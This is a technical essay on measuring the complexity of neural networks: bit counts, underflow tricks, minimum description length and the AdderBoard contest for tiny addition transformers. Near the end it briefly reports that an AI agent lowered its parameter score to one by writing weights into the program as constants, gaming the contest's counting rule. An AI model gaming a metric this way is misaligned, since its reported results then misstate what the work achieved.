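One-bit weights can also rebuild a finely tuned number. If two ReLU neurons each hold a value h, each neuron in the next layer can add them together with a bias of 0 or 1, which gives 2h plus a new binary digit. Starting from zero, the biases 1, 0, 1, 0 produce 1, 2, 5 and 10, so four layers store the number 10 using only weights of 0 and 1. About 2,000 such neurons could hold one of the 1,024-digit numbers in a lookup table. The network would pass any rounding test, because all its weights are already round, yet the table would be just as hard to read. A cap on the bits in each weight doesn't penalise this construction, but a penalty on the total number of bits does, because each stored digit takes six one-bit weights.

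### When the number format does the computing

Counting the bits in the weights also assumes that the computer's arithmetic matches the formula. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an exception, a network with three layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. In exact arithmetic, it is equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product. Ordinary training of this network reached 92% test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and a different training method reached 96.7%.

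The extra ability came from rounding near zero. The smallest normal positive number in float32, here called m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Computers can represent values between 0 and m with less precise numbers, but TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, had these switched off for most operations. Any result between −m and m then became zero, which is called underflow. This makes the order of addition matter. For example, the true sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, and adding m leaves m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, and the total is 2.5m.

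OpenAI's network divides the first layer's outputs by 2¹²⁵ to bring them into this region. An output of 1 becomes 2m and stays nonzero, but any output between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. Each unit therefore blocks weak signals and passes on strong ones, which makes it nonlinear, much like a two-sided ReLU. The last step multiplies the results by 2¹²⁵ to restore their normal size.

Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent, could not exploit this. It applies the rules of calculus to the written formula, in which every operation is linear, so the slopes don't reflect the underflow. Evolution strategies instead make many random changes to the weights, run the actual network with each, and move the weights toward the changes that scored best. The scores therefore include any improvement from underflow.

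This network has no neurons by the usual count, because none of its units is designed to apply a nonlinear function. Its weights might also need few digits. But multiplying its three matrices together to find its rule would give a linear formula whose predictions differ from the network's.

Rounding errors, like underflow, can let a network compute nonlinear functions without containing any. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that such networks can use rounding errors to compute every function from float32 inputs between −1 and 1 to float32 outputs. For example, additions alone can make a staircase function. Between 2²³ and 2²⁴, neighbouring float32 numbers are exactly 1 apart, so adding 8,388,608 (2²³) to 3.4 gives 8,388,611. Subtracting 8,388,608 again leaves 3, which is 3.4 rounded to a whole number.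 L2 would penalise a weight of 8,388,608 enormously, but a count of significant binary digits would penalise it no more than a weight of 1, because both have only one.

The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds them. A simple check is to run the same weights in another number format. In float64, numbers near 10⁻³⁸ are far from underflow, so OpenAI's network would become linear and lose its advantage. The check can also reveal finely tuned weights, such as those in some ten-digit adders that need float64 to work.

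## Minimising the length of the whole description

Each measure so far leaves part of the network uncounted, so information can be stored there instead. A network with few weights can store it in the digits of those weights, one with small weights can store it in the digits of a fraction, and one with one-bit weights can spread it over thousands of weights. Minimum description length (MDL) counts units, connections and digits together, in bits.

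MDL also measures the data in bits, so we can work out when memorising is worthwhile. Suppose the training data are 100 coin flips. With a network that gives heads a probability of 1/2, the data take 100 bits. Another network could store the flips as the binary digits of one weight and predict them perfectly. The data would then take no bits, but the fraction code uses two bits per digit, so the weight would take about 205 bits, before counting the units that read it. If the same 100 flips occurred ten times, the data would take 1,000 bits without the stored copy, so storing them would make the total shorter. A better code could store random flips in about one bit each, but no code can do better on average, so memorising noise never makes the total shorter.

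### Sending the network with the data

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain the sum of the two lengths as the length of a message. Alice has a set of images and their labels, and Bob has only the images. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, she first sends the weights of a network and then sends the labels, using short strings for those to which the network assigns high probability.

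A network shortens the whole description only if it saves more bits on the labels than Alice needs to send it. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training labels. Without a network, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for a total of 199,000 bits. A network that classifies 98.4% of new digits correctly takes over 8.6 million bits if Alice sends its weights in float32. With this crude code, the description is shortest when Alice sends the labels without a network. The result depends heavily on how compactly the code can write the weights.

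Blier and Ollivier also tested whether a description-length objective prevents memorising. They gave the MNIST images random labels, which an ordinary network can memorise, and trained a network with noisy weights, using a penalty like Hinton and van Camp's. The network stored nothing in its weights and gave all ten labels equal probability. With the true labels, the weights made up about half of the total description length.

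### Writing out a whole network

Lan and colleagues encode a network's structure as well as its weights. Each unit's entry includes how many outgoing connections it has. For each connection, the code lists the number of the unit it leads to, its weight, and one bit that shows whether it acts immediately or at the next time step.

The code measures digits, connections and units in bits, so they can be compared. In a network of ten units, a connection to unit 10 with a weight of 1 takes 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 bits. With a weight of 0.02234 it takes 67 bits, almost as many as four connections with a weight of 1. An extra ReLU unit with one simple connection in and one out adds about 40 bits.

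Lan and colleagues searched for short descriptions with a genetic algorithm. It began with 250 groups of 500 random networks without hidden units. At each step, it picked two networks from a group, compared their total description lengths, and replaced the one with the longer description with a randomly changed copy of the other. The change could add or remove a unit, connection or bias, alter a numerator or denominator, flip a sign, or swap one nonlinear function for another. Over 25,000 generations, this produced about three billion new networks.

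For strings such as aaabbb, the search found a network that counts with a single hidden unit. The unit adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every step, so it goes up by 1 for an a and down by 1 for a b. While the a's last, the output for another a is 7/3 and the output for a b is 1. Dividing each by their total gives 0.7 and 0.3, the exact probabilities used to generate the strings. The output for the end of the string is always σ(−15), or about 0.0000003, which has almost no effect until the count reaches zero. The other outputs then become zero, so dividing by the total gives the end of the string a probability of 1.

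Lan and colleagues tried eight tasks. On six of them, with the larger training sets, the networks the search found made no mistakes on the test, and the researchers proved from the weights that these networks keep following the rule on longer inputs. None of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, some of which used L1 or L2, got a perfect score on any of these tasks, even though Lan and colleagues picked the best ones by their test results.

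The search failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched round and square brackets, such as [()]. A network needs a stack to recognise it, because it must store the order of the open brackets. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that stores them as base-3 digits of one unit's value, with 2 for round and 1 for square. After "(" the value is 2, and after "([" it is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next closing bracket must be square. After that bracket, the network divides by 3 and drops the remainder, returning the value to 2.

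With 20,000 training strings, the hand-built network had a total description length of 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the search found. MDL therefore ranked the correct network first, but the search did not find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useless until all its parts are in place, which would prevent the search from building one through gradual improvements.

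The stack also shows a limitation of description length, which counts the digits of the weights but not the digits of the values that units hold while the network runs. A few short weights can pack a long list of brackets into one unit, but in float64 that unit could hold at most about 33 open brackets without error.

### Which objectives keep a correct network

Abudy and colleagues avoided much of the search problem by starting from correct networks and testing which objectives kept them. They extended the earlier comparison, which used an LSTM with weights of 127, to six formal languages. One consists of strings like aaabbb and another of strings like aaabbbccc. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket and Dyck-2 has two. The fifth language contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and the sixth, Toy English, contains sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

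The researchers used 500 training strings for each language and ran three experiments. In the first, a genetic search could change everything about the network. In the second, it could change only weights and biases. In the third, gradient descent adjusted the weights.

The table shows the first experiment's results for the two bracket languages. The test gap is the percentage by which a network's error on test strings exceeds the lowest possible error. The "Error only" networks had no penalty, but Abudy and colleagues limited them to about three times the length of the correct network to stop them growing indefinitely.

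| Objective | Dyck-1: network bits | Dyck-1: test gap | Dyck-2: network bits | Dyck-2: test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct starting network | 113 | 0.0% | 579 | 0.0% |
| MDL | 113 | 0.1% | 327 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 | 7.5% | 1,629 | 16.1% |
| L2 | 1,140 | 10.7% | 2,248 | 21.3% |
| Error only | 353 | 15.1% | 1,757 | 12.5% |

The L1 network for Dyck-1 took 640 more bits to describe than the correct network and saved only 56 bits on the training data. Those savings came from chance patterns in the sample, so the network did worse on the test. Under MDL, it would have scored 584 bits worse than the correct network it replaced.

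A heavier L1 penalty might have done better. The absolute weights add up to 25.6 in the L1 network and 7.0 in the correct one, so the correct network would have had the lower score for any λ above about 3, though another network might then have scored lower than both. MDL avoids the choice of λ because it measures the network and the data in the same unit, but someone still has to choose the code.

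When the search could change only weights and biases, the objectives differed less. On the two counting languages, every objective gave an error within 0.2% of the lowest possible. On Dyck-2, MDL kept the network correct and shortened its description from 579 bits to 490, while the error rose to 2.8% above the lowest possible with L1 and 11.2% above it with L2.

The gradient descent experiment covered only the three languages for which Abudy and colleagues had correct networks with smooth functions. It left out MDL, which gradient descent cannot minimise. Training made every correct network slightly worse. For Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, to 5.0% with L1 and to 4.4% with L2. The weights also lost their round values. Even without a penalty, the code for the Dyck-1 weights grew from 148 bits to 4,876, although the network's behaviour hardly changed.

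Three of the six starting networks came from earlier MDL searches, so MDL kept them, as expected. The other three, for Dyck-2, nested sums and Toy English, are a better test because people built them by hand. The tests for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 use strings of at most ten symbols, which cannot nest more than five deep, so a small gap does not prove that a network can handle deeper nesting.

Abudy and colleagues did not test L0 or the neuron count. They instead argue against sparsity on the grounds that a single weight could hold a whole body of text. A genetic search doesn't need a gradient, so they could have minimised L0 in the same way as MDL. Their results therefore show that MDL did better than magnitude penalties, but not that it does better than counting connections.

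### When the shortest description is wrong

MDL shortened all three hand-built networks when the search could change everything, but two of the shorter versions were no longer correct. The Dyck-2 network shrank from 579 bits to 327, while the encoding of the training data grew by only 9 bits. With 500 strings, that is a large reduction in the total length, even though the new network has a test gap of 2.0%.

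If the 327-bit network's extra error grows in proportion to the number of strings, the correct 490-bit network would give a shorter total description once there were more than about 9,300 strings. With less data, even a perfect search would select the wrong network. Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 strings for Dyck-2 partly so that the data would justify a longer network.

The network for Toy English shrank from 870 bits to 414 and fitted the training sentences slightly better. But on the test it gave zero probability to a word that could correctly come next, which makes the error infinite. Abudy and colleagues report a gap of 2.0% after replacing zeros with 10⁻¹⁰. A rule that happens to hold in every training sentence can be shorter than the real rule, and MDL then favours it. When the search could change only the weights, it found a 552-bit network without this problem, with a gap of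 0.8%.

The network for nested sums gave the best result. It shrank from 967 bits to 431 without fitting the training data any worse, and its test error was 0.4% below the theoretical minimum. An error below the minimum is possible because the test stops at expressions of 40 symbols, so a network can lower its error by giving too little probability to longer ones.

### Why gradient descent cannot follow the fraction code

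Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly as a weight changes, but the length of the fraction code jumps. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits, 0.501 (501/1000) takes 41, and 0.6 (3/5) takes only 13. A small step from one simple value towards another therefore makes the description much longer, and the slope at the starting point does not show that there is a short fraction further on. Lan, Chemla and Katzir plotted the code length around their hand-built LSTM and describe the surface as "hostile to gradient methods". L1 and L2 gave smooth surfaces around the same network.

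Gradient descent also keeps the network's structure fixed, so it cannot add or remove units to shorten the description. A genetic search can, but it has to try changes at random. Abudy and colleagues ran each search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, although the networks had at most a few dozen units. All their gradient descent experiments together took less than an hour on a personal computer.

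They suggest developing faster hardware and software for searches that do not use gradients, and finding a smooth substitute for the fraction code that still favours simple networks.

### A smooth code with several peaks

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) develops such a substitute for transformers. It uses a variational code, meaning one with noisy weights, like Hinton and van Camp's. In the simplest version, sender and receiver share a single bell curve centred on zero, so small, imprecise weights take the fewest bits to send.

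Shaw and colleagues made the shared distribution a sum of several bell curves, known as a Gaussian mixture, and let training move the peaks. If many weights have the same value, a narrow peak can form there and make that value cheap. With very narrow peaks, the cost of a weight approaches

bits = −log₂(share of the weights that have this value)

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 900 are 0, 50 are 20 and 50 are −20. Each zero takes 0.15 bits and each of the others takes 4.3, so the whole set takes about 570 bits. The positions of the peaks take some extra bits, but the code needs to give them only once. A large weight can therefore take few bits, as in the fraction code, but here it does so because other weights have the same value, and it need not be a short fraction.

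The code also has a theoretical guarantee. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and it depends on the programming language only up to a constant, the length of a translator between languages. Shaw and colleagues proved that a mixture code for transformers can get close to this minimum length. As the transformer gets more layers and more room for a program, its shortest description of any dataset comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code could give. Their proof uses a transformer that runs a program written into its prompt. The constant includes the length of describing the weights that run the program, so the guarantee is of little use for networks as small as the single-unit counter.

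The researchers tested the code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A short program can solve it by going through the string one symbol at a time and flipping a stored bit at each 1. The ALTA compiler turned this program into the weights of a 42-layer transformer, which reads one symbol per layer. The researchers compared it with transformers trained from random weights on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols. The last column shows accuracy on strings of 21 to 40 symbols, where guessing would get about 50%.

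| Starting weights | Objective | Network bits | Accuracy on training lengths | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Mixture code | 870 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Mixture code | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Random | Error only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |

The objective strongly favours the compiled solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, but training did not come close to finding it. Bob could receive the 100,000 answers as a plain list in at most 100,000 bits, and the total description using the trained network was about 28 times as long. A simpler version of gradient descent also failed to find the compiled solution, ending at 2.4 million bits for the network and 158,000 for the data.

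Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network with 16 hidden neurons, which only had to copy four yes/no values to its output. Their hand-written solution, with large round weights, took 98.7 bits in total, while the best solution trained from random weights took 337 bits. The shared distribution had several narrow peaks in the hand-written solution, but its peaks merged into one broad curve during training from random weights.

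Random starting weights probably encourage the peaks to merge. The weights are spread smoothly around zero, so a single broad peak describes them better than several narrow ones. Once the peaks have merged, no value away from the centre has a shorter description than the values on either side of it, and the penalty pulls weights towards the centre much as L2 does. A narrow peak could form only after weights had clustered, but little would make them cluster without one.

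The objective now has a slope everywhere, but following it leads to the wrong solution. Lan and colleagues' genetic search failed in a similar way on Dyck-2. In both studies, the short, correct network scored better than anything the search found. Shaw and colleagues tried only some of the possible starting distributions, so another way of starting or adjusting the peaks might work.

### Codes that never write down the weights

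Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes gave surprisingly long descriptions even though training directly minimised their length. The shortest variational code encoded the MNIST labels in 22,200 bits. A prequential code, which does not include the weights, needed 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 bits per label.

To use a prequential code, Alice and Bob first agree on a network structure, starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels at full length. Both then train the same network on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next group in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. He can then train the final network himself, so Alice never has to send it.

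The prequential code also did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Encoding the labels takes 166,000 bits without a network, 89,000 with the best variational code and 45,300 with the best prequential code. The network behind the variational result classified about two thirds of new photographs correctly, compared with 93.3% for the network behind the prequential result. Minimising the variational length had favoured networks that were too small.

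Prequential codes are good evidence that large networks find real regularities in their data, but they don't help us choose a network with simple weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that a prequential length depends on the learning algorithm and does not penalise the model's complexity. A hand-built network has no prequential length because it has no training history.

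Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried to extract the length of the network from a prequential code. They calculate

regret = prequential length − length of the labels using the final network

The final network has learned from all the labels, so it usually predicts them better than the partly trained networks did. The regret is the number of extra bits Alice had to send while the network was still learning. Yang and colleagues proved that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes that the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly and that the weights do not reveal exactly which labels it saw.

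In this theorem, the code for the weights assigns short strings to settings that the training procedure often produces. Weights full of long decimals can therefore have a short description if training usually leads to them. The same weights would have a very long description in the fraction code, and the shorter description doesn't make them any easier for a person to read.

Yang and colleagues tested the regret on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Its correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.92, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation was also above 0.9. Three of those 99 networks had a negative regret, although a length cannot be negative. All three had failed to fit their training data, so the theorem did not apply to them.

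The regret can help predict which networks will do well on new data, but it is not a training penalty. Calculating it requires training in 40 stages, each on more data than the last, and the result does not show which weights to change.

### Penalties that count part of the description

Other researchers have kept gradient descent and penalised only part of the description. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) works with networks that have an adjustable function on each connection instead of a single weight. Each function is a sum of terms, and every term has a gate that training can open or close. Before adjusting for the complexity of individual terms, the penalty is

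penalty = (expected number of open gates) · (log n)/2

where n is the number of training examples. The formula comes from classical statistics. With n examples, one can typically estimate a number to an accuracy of about 1/√n, and writing it to that accuracy takes (log₂ n)/2 bits. For 1,000 examples, that is about 5 bits per term.

This is close to an L0 penalty in which the amount of data sets the strength. A coefficient of 1 adds as much to the penalty as one with many digits, so the information in the digits is again not counted. The paper says that the penalty is not "a complete description-length code". Urdshals and colleagues raise the more general problem that classical formulas of this kind assume each setting of the weights gives different behaviour. In a neural network, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the behaviour.

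Lan, Chemla and Katzir make a related objection to earlier trainable methods, including noisy weights and smooth versions of L0. They suspect that all of these methods still allow small weights with many informative digits. This is true of L0 but less convincing for noisy weights, because a weight that must be accurate to many digits can tolerate only a little noise, and the penalty rises as the noise shrinks.

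Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, moved the penalty from the weights to the network's input. Their system, CompressARC, solves visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle, with no other data. The network turns a noisy input code into the grids, and the objective adds the bits in that code to the bits needed to correct the network's output. After about 20 minutes of training per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the method as replacing a search over very small neural programs with gradient descent.

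Liao and Gu present their method as a search for the shortest program that prints the puzzles, but the objective leaves out the network's weights. Storing the weights in float32 would take about 2.4 million bits for each puzzle, while a plain list of the colours in a 30-by-30 grid takes about 3,000 bits. The result shows that gradient descent can usefully shorten an input code, but not that it can find a network with a short description.

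In a puzzle about colouring boxes by their position, the penalty on the input reduced the information in 14 of the input code's 18 parts to zero during training. The other four held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions. In some repeat runs, the information in one of these four also fell to zero, and the system then usually failed to recover the correct answer.

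## What wins when only parameters are counted: the ten-digit addition contest

In AdderBoard, a public contest that began in early 2026, people and AI coding agents try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In most of the experiments so far, an algorithm did the searching. The only score is the number of parameters (weights and biases). Entrants may give a weight any value, so the contest tests in practice whether a low count leads to finely tuned weights, as the theorems on replacing connections with precision suggest it could.

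### The rules

The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos began by asking two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could to add ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. An entry must now get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, along with ten edge cases such as long chains of carries. The network must contain attention and write its answer one digit at a time, reading each digit back as input before it writes the next. The surrounding program must be generic, so that it does none of the adding.

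The contest counts distinct parameters, so a number used in twenty places counts once, whereas L0 would count it twenty times. Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text, count only if they are learned. These choices are open to dispute. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen weights and stored tables of numbers, so a stored position encoding would add to the total.

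AdderBoard ranks trained networks, whose weights a general algorithm found from data, separately from hand-coded ones, whose weights a person or an agent worked out directly. In April 2026, the records were 62 parameters for a trained network and 10 for a hand-coded one. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-coded network with 5, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes for about a dollar. Ganesan gives the previous best as 6 by a disputed count and 10 by a strict one.

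### The whole sum in one number

Alex Litzenberger's 36-parameter entry, which he describes in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, is the best-documented case of a network that depends on exact numbers. It puts the entire sum into a single number and then reads off the digits from the left, whereas people learn at school to add from the right, one column at a time, carrying a 1 when a column reaches ten.

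The network first works out what each digit is worth. It uses ALiBi, a form of attention that subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, a penalty of ln 10 per position divides the attention by ten per position:

e^(−t · ln 10) = 10^(−t)

where t is the distance in tokens. An attention head looks back at the marker in front of each number (the start of the text, the plus sign or the equals sign). Its signal falls by a factor of ten with every digit and starts again at the next marker, so the digits of both numbers get place values in the right proportions. The network multiplies each digit by its place value.

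A second layer then attends equally to every token so far, which gives the average of these products. The next step is a comparison with their sum, but the network has no convenient way to multiply the average by the number of tokens. Instead, it divides the numbers on the other side of the comparison by the number of tokens and compares them with the average, which gives the same result.

To add 47 + 85 with a three-digit answer, the network multiplies each digit by its place value and sums the products, 40, 7, 80 and 5, to get 132. For the hundreds digit, it compares 132 with 50, 150, 250 and so on, which are each possible digit plus a half, times 100. The closest is 150, so it writes 1. Digits after the equals sign count as negative, so writing the 1 subtracts 100 and leaves 32. For the tens digit, the closest of 5, 15, 25, 35 and so on is 35, so the network writes 3, leaving 2. For the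 last digit, 2 is exactly halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, so the network has to round up to write the correct digit, 2.

No step in this procedure handles a carry. The 7 and the 5 make 12, and the total simply includes it.

### Where the design is delicate

Litzenberger uses float64 because one number has to hold the whole sum, which can have eleven digits. That takes about 37 bits of precision, more than float32 has. Near 15 billion, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1,024 apart, so the last few digits of the answer would be lost.

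The decay must also be precise. When the leading digits of two ten-digit numbers produce a carry, ten units of one place have to equal one unit of the place above. If each place were worth 10.000000001 times the place below instead of 10 times, the two would differ by 1, which is enough to spoil the final digit. The penalty, ln 10 = 2.302585093, must therefore be right to about 11 significant digits.

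Ordinary softmax would ruin the decay, because its shares always add up to 1 and the attention to a marker then depends on all the other tokens. Litzenberger uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator:

share of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + sum of e^(xⱼ) over all tokens)

where x is a token's score. If a marker's score starts at 0, its share is 1/2, and at the next position it is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. That is a drop by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10. Litzenberger adds a bias of −30 to the score, which makes e^x about 10⁻¹³. The 1 then dominates the denominator, and each step divides the share by ten almost exactly. A bias of −20 would not be enough. By a rough calculation, it would change the value of a leading 9 (9 billion) by about 2.

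The bias of −30 only has to be negative enough, so −29 or −31 should work about as well. The weights of 127 in the hand-built LSTM could also vary without any visible effect. The finely tuned number is 2.302585093, despite its modest size.

### One design, six totals

Litzenberger acknowledges how much his total of 36 parameters depends on the counting method. He leaves identity mappings, which copy a value unchanged, out of the count, and he gives several other totals for the design and for slightly modified versions of it. His code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a version with 9 parameters, a count that *TinyAdder* describes as pushing the rules.

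| What counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every nonzero entry in the full matrices (L0) | 95 |
| The same, but copying a value is free | 36 |
| The digit values in the input also serve as the candidate digits | 28 |
| Some heads find their tokens through a fixed position encoding | about 22 |
| The table that turns tokens into numbers is free as well | about 12 |
| Only distinct numbers count, and the program may generate runs such as 0, 1, 2, … | 9 |

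The method of addition is essentially the same in every row, and about as hard to understand. The parameter total falls tenfold because more of the network moves into parts that the contest doesn't count.

Litzenberger also concedes that the decay rate should arguably count as a parameter. It is the number in the design that most needs to be exact, and the total of 36 does not include it.

### One column at a time

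Ganesan's five-parameter network uses the school method of addition. It writes the answer from right to left, and its two attention heads rely on a fixed position encoding that repeats every 11 tokens. Each number takes up 11 tokens (ten digits and a separator), so digits in the same column are 11 tokens apart and a head can find them by their position in the cycle.

The network turns each digit into an angle of ω = 2π/10, a tenth of a turn, per unit. The first head averages the angles of the two digits in the current column, and a weight of 2 turns the average into a sum. The second head looks at the previous column to find out whether it produced a carry. Let s be the sum of the two input digits there, and o the digit that the network wrote. If there was a carry, s − o is 9 or 10. If not, it is 0 or −1. The network computes (s − o)/3, which is at least 3 in the first case and at most 0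 in the second, and a sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5 turns this into a 1 or a 0. Each possible digit k then gets a score:

score(k) = cos(ω · (a + b + carry − k))

where a and b are the digits in the current column. The score is highest when k is the last digit of a + b + carry, because going past 10 brings the angle back to the start. This is the cosine rule of the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, with one frequency instead of five.

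For 47 + 85, the first column gives 7 + 5 = 12, which has the same angle as 2, so the network outputs 2. Then s − o = 12 − 2 = 10, so there is a carry. The next column gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, and the network outputs 3. Here s − o = (4 + 8) − 3 = 9, so there is another carry, and the last digit is 1.

None of the five weights has to be precise. The table lists a rough replacement for each one that, according to Ganesan's formulas, should leave every answer unchanged.

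| Weight | Value | Rough replacement | Fraction code for the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle per unit, ω | 2π/10, or 0.628 | 5/8 | 17 bits |
| Sharpness of attention | 60 | 64 | 19 bits |
| Sharpness of the carry switch | 30 | 32 | 17 bits |
| Carry threshold | 1.5ω, or 0.942 | 1 | 7 bits |
| Gain that turns the average into a sum | 2 | 2 | 9 bits |

With ω = 5/8, ten units make 6.25 radians instead of a full turn of 6.283. The mismatch is about a twentieth of a digit, and the network goes wrong only when the mismatch approaches half a digit. The carry switch has an even wider margin for error. With the rounded weights, its input is about 28 or more when there is a carry and −32 or less when there is not, so the sigmoid is saturated in both cases.

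The five replacements together have seven significant binary digits and take 69 bits in the fraction code. Litzenberger's decay rate, ln 10, needs about 35 significant binary digits. The fraction 254,834/110,673 approximates it about as accurately as necessary and takes 73 bits in the same code. A magnitude penalty would give the opposite ranking, because the square of ln 10 is about 5, while the squares of Ganesan's five weights add up to about 4,500, nearly all from the two weights that act as switches.

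### Which entries need exact numbers

Litzenberger's approach is rare among the leading entries. In April, the board listed 21 hand-coded networks, and Papailiopoulos's short descriptions mention float64 for only two of them, Litzenberger's and one with 33 parameters. The 33-parameter network also uses ALiBi to collect digits into a running sum, from which it gets the carries. It "anchors" the softmax with a value of e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴. A token that large would dominate the denominator and keep the other tokens' shares in exact proportion, as the −30 does in Litzenberger's design.

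The six networks smaller than these two, with 10 to 31 parameters, appear to work column by column. Their descriptions mention position encodings that pick out matching digits, and several mention a few ReLU neurons that detect a carry or an overflow past 9. A one-line description could leave out a constant that must be very precise, but a column-by-column design has little need for one because no number has to hold more than a couple of digits.

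Some of these designs do contain large values. *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* (Arch222) describes a 22-parameter network, written by Codex, that includes a large constant next to the digit values. Without it, normalisation would use a larger divisor for a 9 than for a 2. With a constant of 1,000, for example, a digit changes the divisor by at most 0.004%, so all digits shrink by nearly the same factor. A constant of 900 or 2,000 would work just as well.

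The contest produced finely tuned networks, but simpler designs overtook them. This doesn't contradict the theorems on precision, which are about functions with no short rule. Addition has a short rule, and the contest's rules let a network carry it out with few counted parameters. Lining up the columns is perhaps the hardest part for a transformer, and a fixed position encoding does that without adding to the parameter count.

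The same rules also make the totals misleading. Ganesan's count of five leaves out the period of 11, the positions the two heads attend to, the cosine, and the way the parts connect, all of which a person needs to know to understand the network. Lan and colleagues' code would count units and connections, but under the contest's rules a designer can lower the total by moving information from the weights into the architecture.

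At the extreme, this produces a network with almost no parameters. In a later session, Ganesan's system "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by writing four of the five weights into the program as ordinary constants, though the network still did the same arithmetic. Ganesan went back to a stricter rule that also counts constants that act as weights, which brought the total back to five. The agents had themselves mentioned the loophole when the system prompted them about risks in their work.

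### Delicate but easy to explain

Litzenberger's network fails one of the indirect tests of readability, since a copy with its decay rate rounded to six digits would get most sums wrong. But it passes the main test, because a reader can use his account, which is only a few pages long, to add numbers exactly as the network does and to predict where it will fail. For example, the network should break in float32, or if someone extends it to 16-digit numbers, whose sums can exceed the 53 binary digits of float64.

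One reason is that the exact number has a simple meaning. The digits of 2.302585093 come from a short formula, ln 10, and anyone who knows that the network needs a factor of ten can work them out. The stored numbers in He and Papakonstantinou's lookup networks have no such formula. The fraction code gives both kinds of number long descriptions. A code that included logarithms would describe ln 10 briefly, although the network would still need all its digits to run.

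Ganesan's design is more robust, but it is also limited to ten digits because its position encoding repeats every 11 tokens. Arch222 says the 22-parameter network does not support longer numbers either. To handle them, a column-by-column design needs a different period, while Litzenberger's needs about 3.3 more bits of precision for every extra digit.

### What training finds

Litzenberger doubts that training could find his network. The network computes scores so large that they would almost certainly make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in float64.

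Training seems able to find a short version of the same idea. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) replaces attention with a short convolution that combines the digits in three neighbouring columns. In Liu's hand construction, the columns have weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the total shows whether a carry is coming. Liu says that such graded weights are hard to learn, and the trained network needed 181 parameters, while the construction needs about ten. But the trained weights ended up in roughly the same ratio, 100 to 10 to 1.

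Liu puts the hand construction's accuracy at 99.5%, since it fails only when there are three carries in a row, but this seems to be the figure for a single digit. Eight of the eleven digits in an answer can go wrong in this way, so only about 96% of whole sums would be correct, which is below the contest's threshold. A fourth weight of 0.001 would raise that share to about 99.7%. A network can therefore qualify without following the rule for addition, as long as it takes enough digits into account to get most random sums right. Long chains of carries are so rare that they barely affect the test score, just as very long strings barely affected the error of Lan, Chemla and Katzir's LSTMs.

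Long carries are rare, which also makes training harder. Zarechnev had to start with a mixture in which 80% of the examples were heavy in carries, then reduce that share to zero. Earlier versions of the network learned the task from only about one in ten random starts, but all three starts tested with the new mixture succeeded.

The resulting 57-parameter network got all 10,010 test sums right. It places the digits 0 to 9 along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart, so three numbers define all ten positions. In the previous version, according to the interactive guide *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, attention averages the positions of the two digits in a column, and the height of the average on the arc indicates their sum. Two hidden neurons detect whether the sum reaches 10. The older *Understanding Addition in Transformers* also found that a trained one-layer transformer handles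 each digit of the answer separately. Trained adders thus tend to resemble the column-by-column designs more than Litzenberger's.

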